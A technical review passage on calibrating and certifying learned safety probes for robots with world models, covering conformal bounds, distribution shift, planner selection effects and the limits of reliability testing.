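Earlier work also used thresholds of this kind. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which limits the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm, mentions an algorithm by Tong and colleagues that uses a ranked score from one class as the threshold. It also mentions Luo and colleagues' robot warning systems, which have a provable miss rate.

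Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration on the real robot that tilts an opaque bottle of rice. The danger score was the highest spill probability that the world model and its classifier predicted over the next 16 steps. With 50 recorded spills and $\delta = 0.12$, the threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with a touch sensor. With a full bottle, each filter allowed 7 of 50 pours (14%), close to the target. Although both filters had the same bound, with an empty bottle the colour-only filter allowed only 18% of the harmless pours, while the one with touch allowed 60%.

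In that experiment, the scores came from imagined latents, while the labels came from what actually happened to the rice. The calibration therefore covers the combined errors of the world model and the classifier, at least over 16 steps. It doesn't need the growing safety margin that ruled out the cool pan after 25 steps. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, also calibrate safety predictions made from a world model's forecasts. They warn that over long horizons the forecasts can drift from the evaluator's training data, which distorts the estimated risk.

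### A block that the planner's latent leaves out

In the maze study, a planner uses a learned world model to steer a ball to a goal. A block lies in one of seven places, chosen at random for each episode. The encoder receives camera images and measurements of the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes. The filter checks each action before the pushes begin and makes the ball brake if it rejects the action. The researchers labelled an action as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the five pushes or while braking afterwards.

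The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards. They set aside 600 episodes for calibration and drew only one hazard from each of the 598 that contained a suitable one, because hazards from the same episode resemble each other. They repeated the draw 200 times and averaged the results.

They compared three latents:

- The planner latent has 192 numbers and comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
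- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, with the error in predicting the safety label added to its training loss.
- The safety latent has 20 numbers and comes from a separate encoder trained on the safety labels alone. The planner keeps using the unchanged world model.

They trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it at $\delta = 0.02$.

Before looking at the classifiers, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian wanted to know how many safe actions each latent forces a filter to refuse. The fiber defect could not tell them. When the only record of safety is a yes-or-no label, the defect is 1 as soon as a single fiber mixes safe and unsafe cases, so it can't rank encoders. Nor do two recorded images ever give exactly the same latent. The researchers therefore grouped similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into 9 bins, and called each combination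 of a cluster and a bin a cell. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose three cells contain 60, 30 and 10 safe actions and 0, 1 and 9 hazards. Then $D_0 = (30 + 10)/100 = 0.4$.

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least the share $D_0$ of the safe actions if it is to accept none of the recorded hazards. It has to refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, including the safe actions in that cell. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches the minimum.

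The overlap depends heavily on cell size, since one hazard is enough to rule out the 30 safe actions in the example. Raising the number of clusters from 50 to 200 reduced the safety latent's overlap from about 0.53 to 0.37. If each cell held a single action, the overlap would be zero for every latent. A single value therefore means little, but the measure is useful for comparing latents at the same number of clusters.

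| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block, accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

Every filter accepted about 2% of all hazards, consistent with the bound (the two values of 2.1% are within two standard errors of it). But the filter on the planner latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, while the filter on the safety latent accepted 2.9% of them and refused about half as many safe actions.

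The last row explains the difference. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, velocity and action, and moved only the block, so that the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. On the planner latent, the filter made the same decision for both scenes of every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The block is visible in this encoder's input images, but the latent does not contain it.

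Adding the labels to the world model's training hardly helped. This is a little surprising, because in the cart and pole experiment an extra training term for the cart's position removed most of the fiber defect. That term may have worked better because it specified the missing quantity directly, while a safe-or-unsafe label gives only indirect information about it. However, the researchers tried joint training only once, with one weight on the label term, so a different weight might do better.

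The overlap predicted which latent was best but not how many safe actions would be refused. On the planner latent, the overlap was at least 0.96, but the trained classifier refused only 30% of the safe actions, because a classifier can give different outputs within one cell. The safety latent's advantage also depends on how strict the filter has to be. At $\delta = 0.2$, all three filters refused about 4% of the safe actions.

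The researchers then let the planner choose the actions. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but the ball hit something at the end of 48% of all episodes. The filter on the planner latent cut these collisions to 4% of episodes, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals. With the filter on the safety latent, the planner again reached 72% of the goals, and 7% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly with a wall. In this experiment, the safety-latent filter used a different classifier, trained together with its encoder, so the comparison is less controlled than the one in the table.

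Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out that the results come from one environment and one world model, and that they compare particular classifiers, not the best possible ones for each latent. They leave hardware tests to future work. They also leave open how to extend the bound from random actions to those a planner proposes. The two kinds of actions are not exchangeable, which matters a great deal in use.

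### On average, or for each kind of case

The certified rate in the maze was a marginal guarantee. It limits the share of misses among all hazards, so the miss rate for one kind of hazard can still be high if the rate for the rest is low. The two rates for the planner latent imply that the block caused at most about 12% of the hazards, since $0.018/0.153 \approx 0.12$. A conditional guarantee would have to hold for block hazards alone.

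Calibrating only on hazards already makes the guarantee conditional on the pan being overheated. A bound on the error rate over all pans would be much weaker, since a probe that always outputs "safe" can meet it when overheated pans are rare.

Ideally, the bound would hold for each individual camera image, so that if this exact image shows a hazard, the filter accepts it with probability at most $\delta$. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) builds on earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman to explain why no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the data. A particular camera image practically never occurs twice. However many similar images the engineer has labelled safe, this one could still show a hazard, and the calibration data would look the same either way. A guarantee for all possible distributions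 has to cover that possibility, so the filter can accept the image with probability at most $\delta$. The same reasoning applies to nearly every other image, including those of cool pans, so at $\delta = 0.02$ the filter would have to refuse at least 98% of all images.

Real pans don't behave this erratically, and the result no longer applies if an engineer assumes that similar images show similar temperatures. But that is an assumption about $g$, the undefined path from the pan to the image file, and these bounds were attractive because they required no assumptions about $g$.

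Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker demand. The bound no longer has to hold for every image, but it does have to hold within every group that makes up at least a share $q$ of the cases. There is a crude way to achieve this, which is to calibrate at the stricter level $\delta q$. For any such group of hazards,

$$P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{group}) \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{accepted})}{P(\text{group})} \;\le\; \frac{\delta q}{q} = \delta.$$

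Their main theorem is that no distribution-free method can do meaningfully better than this crude one. They prove it for methods that predict an interval for a number, such as a temperature, and they compare methods by the width of their intervals.

With the crude method, the engineer has to calibrate at 0.2% to keep misses at 2% within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the hazards. This takes at least 499 hazards instead of 49. In the maze data, the stricter calibration increased the share of safe actions refused from 30% to 67% for the filter on the planner latent, and from 16% to 28% for the filter on the safety latent. Groups smaller than a tenth of the hazards still have no guarantee at 2%.

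With a practical amount of data, an engineer can get a guarantee for each group named in advance, such as steel pans and cast-iron pans. Vovk shows that calibrating separately within each group is enough. Each group then needs its own $1/\delta - 1$ labelled hazards, so ten groups at a level of 0.1% need 9,990. Rare groups take the most data to cover. If smokeless steel pans are one in a hundred of the overheated pans, an engineer who collects pans at random needs about 99,900 overheated ones to find 999 of that kind. Overheating steel pans on purpose would be far less work.

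If the filter can't tell which group a new case belongs to, the engineer can use the lowest group threshold for every case. This satisfies all the group bounds at once, but the filter refuses more actions. On the planner latent, a threshold low enough to catch 98% of the block hazards would also stop many safe actions, because the latent doesn't show where the block is. Calibration by group replaces misses that were hidden in the average with visible refusals, but it doesn't repair the latent.

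Longer lists of groups need more data, and some families of groups are so rich that no realistic amount is enough. One example is the family of all groups that an engineer could form by cutting the latent space in two with a flat boundary. For a latent of 544 numbers, another theorem by Barber and colleagues implies that with 271 or fewer labelled examples, no method does better than the crude one, at least if it has to work for all exchangeable data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes later attempts at a middle way, including one by Zhang and Candès that also assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution.

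Someone still has to think of the groups, just as someone had to think of smoke as a possible correlate. The researchers could identify the block hazards because a simulator can show whether the same action would have been safe without the block.

### Wrong labels

All these bounds count errors relative to the labels. Suppose a loose thermometer leads the engineer to label 3% of the overheated pans "safe". Those pans are then left out of the calibration hazards. If the probe accepts all of them, the true miss rate can reach $0.97 \times 2\% + 3\% \approx 4.9\%$, even though a correct calibration certified 2%.

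The opposite mistake, including cool pans in the list of hazards, is safer. Cool pans will tend to have the lowest danger scores on that list. Eleven of them among 598 would be enough to set the threshold in the maze calculation, and the filter would then refuse many cool pans. The engineer would notice because the robot would rarely cook.

The worst case is a probe that makes the same mistakes as the labeller, as the human simulator does. If both miss smokeless hot pans, the test counts those false-safe readings as correct, and a larger test set doesn't expose them. The labels' error rate therefore limits what a test can certify. Showing a miss rate of one in a million requires labels that miss hazards less often than that.

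Mistakes in the training labels do much less harm than mistakes in the calibration labels. In the maze study, the researchers trained every encoder and classifier on an earlier set of labels that didn't count contacts during the five pushes. The miss rates on the corrected labels were still near 2%. Poor training labels make a filter refuse more than necessary, but the bound depends on the labels used for calibration.

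Even accurate labels may follow a rule that only approximates the danger. Kim and colleagues counted a pour as a spill if more than five grains of rice were visible outside the bottle. Their bound therefore applies only to spills of at least six visible grains. Ignoring smaller spills is fine for rice but would be less acceptable for hot oil.

### Failure rates too low to test

Overheating 3,000 pans on one hob, at ten minutes each, takes 500 hours, which a company could manage. Three million pans would take 57 years. Safety-critical systems often need much lower failure rates than even a test of three million pans could establish.

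In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test systems such as flight controllers. They give the usual requirement as a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a mission of one to ten hours. At $10^{-9}$ for ten hours, the average time to a failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, which is more than a million years with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the system processes ten inputs a second, the same requirement allows a failure probability of $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. By the $3/n$ rule, certifying a probe to that level would take about $10^{15}$ trials without an error.

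Butler and Finelli considered whether better use of the data could shorten the test. One idea is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the trend in failure probability. They fitted such a trend to a program whose failure probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input after six repairs. According to the fitted line, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, so nobody could check along the way whether the trend still held.

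Slow systems are easier to test. For a program that makes one decision a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure in testing is only 1.3 years. This might give some hope of testing a probe in a fast simulator, if engineers trust the simulator's images. But Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

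Redundant probes could also reduce the testing needed, but this argument depends on the probes failing independently. If two probes each miss one hazard in a thousand and their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard only once in a million, and two tests on 3,000 hazards each seem to be enough. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Probes that share a latent are likely to be even less independent, since no second probe on the planner latent could have detected the block either.

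A test that shows no joint failures can't establish independence at the required level. Suppose each version of a program fails once in $10^4$ hours, and joint failures occur once in $10^5$ hours. A year of testing will most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who concludes from this that the versions are independent will estimate a three-version system's failure rate at $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, when it is about $10^{-5}$.

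Other writers on software reliability agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels of reliability one can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through statistical testing.

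Butler and Finelli conclude that developers must either accept a failure rate high enough to verify by testing or give up on establishing the rate by experiment, and they find neither option very appealing. They argue that choosing between redundancy and formal verification for such systems has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can confirm.

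## Carrying the error bound over to real use

A miss rate measured on test pans applies to new pans only if they come from the same source. Robots at work can break this condition in three ways:

- The environment changes. A customer's kitchen may have copper pans, an induction hob or grease on the camera lens, none of which the laboratory had.
- The planner chooses unusual actions. The engineer calibrated on ordinary cooking or, as in the maze study, on random actions, whereas a planner looks for the actions with the best predicted results.
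- The probe has to judge imagined latents, although the engineer usually fits it to encoded ones.

A planner that tries something odd in a new kitchen may well do all three at once.

### Why a planner finds the probe's mistakes

Suppose a planner generates 1,000 candidate plans for frying onions. Each has, independently, a 0.1% chance of being a plan that overheats the pan although the probe reads "safe". If the robot picked a plan at random, it would pick a misread one 0.1% of the time. But the chance that the list contains at least one misread plan is

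$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

When the planner picks the plan with the highest probe score, the risk stays at about 0.1% if misread plans score no higher than the rest. If they score higher than every safe plan, the risk is 63%.

Plans whose safety the probe greatly overestimates can be expected to rank near the top, because a plan can score highly either by being very safe or by having a large error in its favour. Suppose the probe estimates how many degrees a pan will stay below the temperature limit. A pan has to be hot to fry onions, so the plans that are actually safe have margins between 0 and 40 °C. The probe is usually off by 2 or 3 degrees, but for one plan, which uses a smokeless pan that will reach 280 °C, it is off by 80. That plan's true margin is $-30$, but its score is 50, higher than any safe plan's.

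The same thing can happen when the planner doesn't maximise the probe's score. Suppose it looks for the fastest plan that the probe classifies as safe. Plans that are really safe can't heat the pan above 250 °C, which limits their speed. An unsafe plan that the probe misclassifies as safe can exceed that temperature, so it may well be the fastest plan the planner finds.

Searching over more candidate plans makes it more likely that the probe misreads at least one, and with 10,000 candidates a misread plan is almost certain. Training a model against the probe may also make the probe less reliable.

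### Bounds on how much the error can grow

Let $A$ be the set of situations that give a false-safe reading. Write $P(A)$ for their frequency in calibration and $Q(A)$ for their frequency in use. If no situation is more than $\kappa$ times as frequent in use as in calibration, then adding up the situations in $A$ gives

$$Q(A) \le \kappa\, P(A).$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and $\kappa = 50$, the error rate in use is at most 5%. It reaches 5% when the situations the probe misreads are exactly the ones that became 50 times as frequent. The same bound holds for the miss rate among overheated pans if $P$ and $Q$ both refer to overheated pans only.

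Selection by a planner is one of the few shifts for which $\kappa$ follows from the design. If the planner picks one of $N$ candidates, it can choose a misread plan only if the list contains one, and the chance of that is at most $N P(A)$. So $\kappa$ is at most $N$. For 1,000 candidates and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 100%, which is useless but not far above the 63% from the exact calculation. To keep the risk after selection at 0.1%, the engineer would have to show that at most one in a million candidates is misread. By the $3/n$ rule, this takes about three million trials without an error, all on plans from the planner's own generator. The bound does not apply to a planner that adjusts a plan step by step to raise its score, because such a planner has no fixed $N$.

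A situation that never occurred in calibration has an infinite $\kappa$. An engineer can account for such cases separately. If they make up a share $\rho$ of the cases in use, and $\kappa$ covers the remaining ones, then

$$Q(A) \le \rho + \kappa\, P(A).$$

With $\rho = 1\%$, $\kappa = 10$ and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 2%. Half of this comes from the new cases, because without labels we have to assume the probe misreads all of them.

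People rarely know $\kappa$ or $\rho$. To estimate $\kappa$, the engineer needs to know how often each situation will occur in a kitchen where the robot hasn't yet worked. Counting requires grouping similar latents, as in the maze study, and a group's average ratio can be much lower than the ratio for some of the latents in it. Steel pans might be only twice as common in the kitchen as in the laboratory, while overheated steel pans that give off no smoke are 50 times as common. The ratio also depends on the planner, so a software update can change it.

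### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

The bounds allow a large loss of reliability but don't show that one happens. The most systematic measurements of this loss come from language models. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They used 1,800 training examples each time but varied the source. In the easiest case, the training and test examples came from the same dataset, while in the hardest, the training examples came from a single dataset for a different task, such as summarising articles when the test task was answering questions.

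Their measure is based on discarding answers in the order in which the probe distrusts them. A score of 1 means that the probe orders the answers as well as someone who knows which are wrong, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. These are the results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test sets:

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Many datasets, excluding the test one | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
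|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Activations, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention, two-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| No probe, only the model's probability for its answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The first and third probes perform equally well on familiar data. On a different task, one keeps about half its score and the other does worse than chance, so it tends to discard good answers first. A calibration set drawn from the familiar data would not have revealed this difference. On longer answers, even the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12.

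Linear probes still did well when the researchers trained and tested them within each dataset, so the activations still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed between datasets. This is awkward for a safety argument. An engineer could test whether the latent contains the pan's heat, in the laboratory and again in the customer's kitchen, and get a good result both times. The old probe could still fail in the kitchen, and fitting a new one requires thermometer readings from there.

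The size of these losses may not carry over to robots. The probes predict whether an answer is correct, which is a vaguer property than temperature, and changing tasks is probably a bigger shift than changing kitchens. The losses also depend on the scoring method. When a language model judged correctness, the middle-layer probe fell only from 0.68 to 0.48 on several different tasks. However, Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes can be substantially less robust than small networks, depending on how they are trained, and people making safety arguments tend to prefer linear probes because they are easy to examine.

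### World models outside their data

A probe can give a false-safe reading on an imagined latent even if it makes no mistake about that latent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that must stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training data contained no runs into the rectangle. When given actions that would drive the car into it, the world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. A probe that reads "safe" here is right about the predicted scene, even though the real car would be in the rectangle.

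These errors seem to be biased towards familiar situations. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared rollouts from Dreamer's recurrent state-space model with rollouts from models that predict physical quantities directly, such as joint angles. From an unusual starting point, the physical models' predictions became unstable, which made the error visible. Dreamer's latent rollouts drifted back to regions that the training data covered well, even where the real system would have gone elsewhere. The plots of this drift are qualitative, and the paper presents them as observations, not definitive findings. It also reports that Dreamer's model overestimates rewards when the familiar region has high rewards. In a kitchen where most recorded cooking went well, the model might therefore predict that an odd plan will succeed, and the planner would then prefer that plan.

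In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) examined a model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 simulated control tasks, and found three kinds of error. The model may misperceive the scene before it predicts anything, as when it reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. It may ignore the action, so that it predicts much the same future whether the burner is turned up or down. Or its predictions may depart from the physics over a long rollout, as when the ball in a game of Pong teleports back into play after a point.

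Misperception matters even for a filter that uses no imagined latents, because the error occurs in the encoder. The squared error of reconstructed images was about a hundred times as large on ten unseen tasks as on familiar ones. If an encoder represents a new kitchen as the most similar kitchen in its training data, a probe applied to the encoded camera image will describe that kitchen instead of the new one.

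All three kinds occurred mostly where training data were sparse, so Hansen and Wang recommend collecting more data there. Further training on 50 runs of human play per new task brought the image error back to roughly its level on familiar tasks. But training the encoder further changes its latents, so the engineer has to refit and recalibrate the probe.

An average accuracy over the test set would hide much of this. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that one can't infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, because an error at any stage, from observation to updating, can lead to unsafe decisions.

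### Reweighting the calibration data

If an engineer knows how the frequencies change, they can correct for the change in conformal calibration. They weight each held-out hazard by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in calibration, then limit the weighted share of hazards that the filter accepts.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 overheated calibration pans are smokeless, but one in five overheated pans in the customer's kitchen will be. To match the kitchen, each smokeless pan gets a weight of 20 and each of the others about 0.8. A single smokeless pan then carries 2% of the total weight, so if the allowed miss rate is 2%, accepting one of them would use up the whole allowance. By a common rule of thumb, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, the 1,000 weighted pans provide only about as much information as 215 equally weighted ones.

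The method assumes that the weights are right and that only frequencies change, so a smokeless pan with a given latent must be exactly as likely to be overheated in the kitchen as in the laboratory. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of pan that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples to reweight. If the robot uses a planner, the weights also go out of date when the engineer changes the threshold, because the filter then accepts different plans and the robot reaches different states.

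### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès, needs no weights. It makes a prediction with an error margin at every step, observes whether the truth fell outside the margin, and widens or narrows the next margin accordingly. Let $\alpha$ be the target rate of errors, and let $e_t$ be 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. The method keeps a working level that starts at $\alpha_1 = \alpha$ and updates it by

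$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \beta(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a wider margin. The guarantee comes from simple bookkeeping. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows that $\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha$ equals $\beta T$ times the difference between the target and the actual error rate. When $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, the method makes the margin infinite, so no further error can occur. When it reaches 1, the method accepts nothing, so an error is certain. The working level therefore can't stray more than $\beta$ beyond the range from 0 to 1, and

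$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \beta}{T\beta}.$$

This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $17/T$, so after 1,000 steps the error rate is within 1.7 percentage points of 20%.

But the bound holds only as a long-run average. If the method errs on 1% of steps, all of those errors could fall in the one minute of the evening when the pan is close to the limit. The method also needs feedback after every step on whether it was wrong. A kitchen robot without a thermometer can't check whether a "safe" reading was correct, and if it lifts the pan as a precaution, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

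Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, therefore apply the method to a quantity that the robot can observe at each step, the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the latent that the encoder computes from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent distances into a radius. The filter then searches within that radius of the next predicted latent for the point with the lowest safety value, and treats that point as the true latent. A second calibration, on whole recorded runs, caps the radius to keep the search near physically plausible latents.

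In one simulation, a car drove into a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error rose at once and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle, while the car collided under each of the three older filters. In a test on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the researchers replayed recorded failures with delayed camera images. The new filter rescued twice as many runs as the best of the older filters.

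The accompanying theorem is weaker than the experimental results. With the settings for the real arm, it states that the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most 45% plus a term that shrinks with time, with probability at least 75%. Cao and Bansal say that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and they note that the filter can break this condition by taking recovery actions that the calibration runs don't contain.

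The calibration covers distances between latents. Like any monitor of prediction errors, it does not check the probe. If the probe misreads smokeless pans that the world model predicts perfectly, the radius even shrinks and the filter becomes less conservative. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) similarly calibrates a measure of how similar a latent is to a user's picture of a failure, then applies the same threshold to an uncalibrated learned safety value, assuming that this value's errors are marginal.

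### Detectors of unfamiliar latents

Another approach is to stop the robot from relying on predictions that look unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent from the present one and the action. The networks should agree only where training data are plentiful. The filter treats any transition on which they strongly disagree as a failure to avoid, just like a spill.

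They tested this on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions. Without a filter, 41% of the attempts failed. An ordinary latent safety filter reduced this to 30%, and the filter with the detector reduced it to 20%. The filter with the detector also overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of the attempts unfinished, compared with 1%.

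How many unsafe states a detector catches depends on what it checks. In a test with the simulated car, the training data contained no states from the unsafe region. A filter that checked only whether the predicted latent looked familiar detected 56% of the unsafe states, while one that used the networks' disagreement about the transition detected 95%. The first filter missed many because the world model tends to turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking latent, as with the car that jumped out of the rectangle.

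Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement by conformal calibration, using only familiar examples because unfamiliar ones are by definition missing from the data. The resulting guarantee limits how often the detector raises a false alarm on familiar runs, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, which is the error that matters for a safety argument. In the car test, setting the threshold 0.3 above its calibrated value cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

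The added assumption, that the networks disagree wherever the world model is wrong, does not always hold. In the slippery zone that Cao and Bansal built, disagreement stayed below the threshold until the collision because all the networks had learned the same dry-road dynamics. Berger and colleagues found a related failure in long rollouts, where disagreement falls as the latents drift back to familiar regions but the true error remains. A detector could therefore raise the alarm early in a rollout and stop later, when the prediction is worse. However, when Cao and Bansal deliberately disturbed the world model of a simulated arm, the detector had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, though the arm often stalled.

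Hansen and Wang propose signals that need no labels either. One of them decodes a predicted latent into an image, re-encodes it and measures how far the result is from the original latent. In about 9,000 held-out sequences, each of their three signals had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of the rollout. This is good enough for deciding where to collect more data, but it isn't a bound, because many bad rollouts could still have a low signal. *MEND* (2026) goes further and corrects suspicious parts of a predicted latent by moving them towards valid ones. I'd be wary of using that step on its own for a safety check, because it makes the latent a more plausible input to the probe whether or not the latent is closer to what will happen.

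All these detectors test whether a latent is familiar, but the probe can still misclassify a familiar latent. If smokeless hot pans were common in the world model's training videos but rare among the labelled pans, no detector of this kind would flag them.

### Learning that certifies or refuses

In one line of work, the check for shift leads to a proof about the error rate. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learning algorithm receives labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new setting, such as latents from the customer's kitchen without thermometer readings. It then either accepts and outputs a classifier, or rejects. It must meet two conditions with high probability. If it accepts, the classifier's error rate in the new setting is at most $\epsilon$. If the inputs in both settings have the same distribution,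 it accepts. The second condition rules out an algorithm that always rejects.

An error rate can be certified without labels from the new setting, as a simple case shows. Suppose the latent consists of two numbers, and one straight line through the origin perfectly separates safe from unsafe pans in both the laboratory and the kitchen. The labelled pans show that the direction of this line is within 0.9° of an estimate. The lines that are still possible fill two wedges on opposite sides of the origin, each 1.8° wide. Outside the wedges, all these lines classify pans the same way, so the estimated line must be correct there.

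If the laboratory latents are spread evenly in all directions, 1% of them fall in the wedges. The algorithm then calculates the share of kitchen latents that fall there. If that share is also about 1%, the error rate in the kitchen can't be much above 1%, however different the pans are otherwise. If the share is 20%, the algorithm rejects. This test doesn't require estimating $\kappa$ or assuming anything about which pans the kitchen contains.

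For boundaries that don't pass through the origin, this method alone would need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. Klivans and colleagues therefore combine it with a comparison of the moments of the two sets of inputs, such as their averages and covariances. Their results for flat boundaries, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, are as follows:

| Boundary | Distribution of the training inputs | Must a perfect boundary exist? | Running time |
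|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, through the origin | Isotropic and log-concave | No | Polynomial in $d/\epsilon$ |
| Any flat boundary | Standard Gaussian | Yes | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Any flat boundary | Standard Gaussian, or uniform on the corners of a cube | No | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |

An isotropic distribution is centred at zero and has the same spread in every direction. A log-concave distribution has a single hump and thin tails. Certificates also exist for decision trees and for regions with several flat sides, but not for everything a computer can learn. For general convex regions, every algorithm of this kind needs time exponential in $d$.

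A linear probe has the right form because its boundary is flat, but its latents usually keep it from getting a certificate. An engineer can shift and rescale the latents to make them isotropic, but ordinary training doesn't give their distribution a single hump. If the labelled pans form a cool cluster and a hot one, as in the example with heat and smoke, the distribution has two humps. Klivans and colleagues note that the algorithm could test for a single hump instead of assuming it, but the test should reject such data.

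The running time is another obstacle. When overheated pans are rare, the boundary lies well away from the centre of the data, so the first row of the table doesn't apply. With 544 coordinates and $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, the second row gives roughly $544^7$, or about $10^{19}$, steps, even if we ignore the constant in the exponent. In the third row, the exponent is about a million.

When no perfect boundary exists, the certificate also contains a term that nobody can measure without new labels:

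$$\lambda = \min_f \big[\text{error of } f \text{ in the old setting} + \text{error of } f \text{ in the new setting}\big],$$

where $f$ ranges over all the allowed boundaries. The certified error is then a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of this size. Suppose an induction hob heats pans without changing how they look, so that 5% of the kitchen's pans have latents that meant "cool" in the laboratory and are now overheated. No single boundary is right in both places, and $\lambda$ is about 5%. The inputs may look the same as before, in which case the algorithm accepts. The probe results from Stacey and colleagues don't measure $\lambda$, since some other probe might have worked on both tasks, but they do show that a boundary can be good in one setting and bad in the next.

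*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) is a later extension that suits some probes better. It certifies networks that predict a number, such as a temperature, instead of a yes or no, and the distribution of training inputs doesn't need to have a single hump. Its fastest algorithm requires bounded training inputs, which some encoders guarantee by construction, and a condition called hypercontractivity, which limits how heavy the tails of polynomials in the inputs can be. The algorithm needs this condition so that its tests pass when nothing has shifted. If the condition fails, the main result should be needless rejections, not false certificates.

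We can derive a statement about safety from such a certificate, which limits the root-mean-square error. Suppose it guarantees an error of at most 2 °C in the customer's kitchen. By Chebyshev's inequality, the prediction is off by 20 °C or more on at most $(2/20)^2 = 1\%$ of pans. If the robot stops whenever the predicted temperature reaches 230 °C, at most 1% of all pans can be above 250 °C without the robot stopping. The 2 °C figure includes the term $\lambda$, so it depends on the assumption that the same network would predict well in both kitchens.

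Even a valid certificate bounds only the average error in one setting. If the planner's behavior changes, the latents come from a new distribution and the algorithm has to be run again. The algorithm also certifies only the classifier it outputs, so an engineer can't use it to approve a probe that is already part of a proof.

### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

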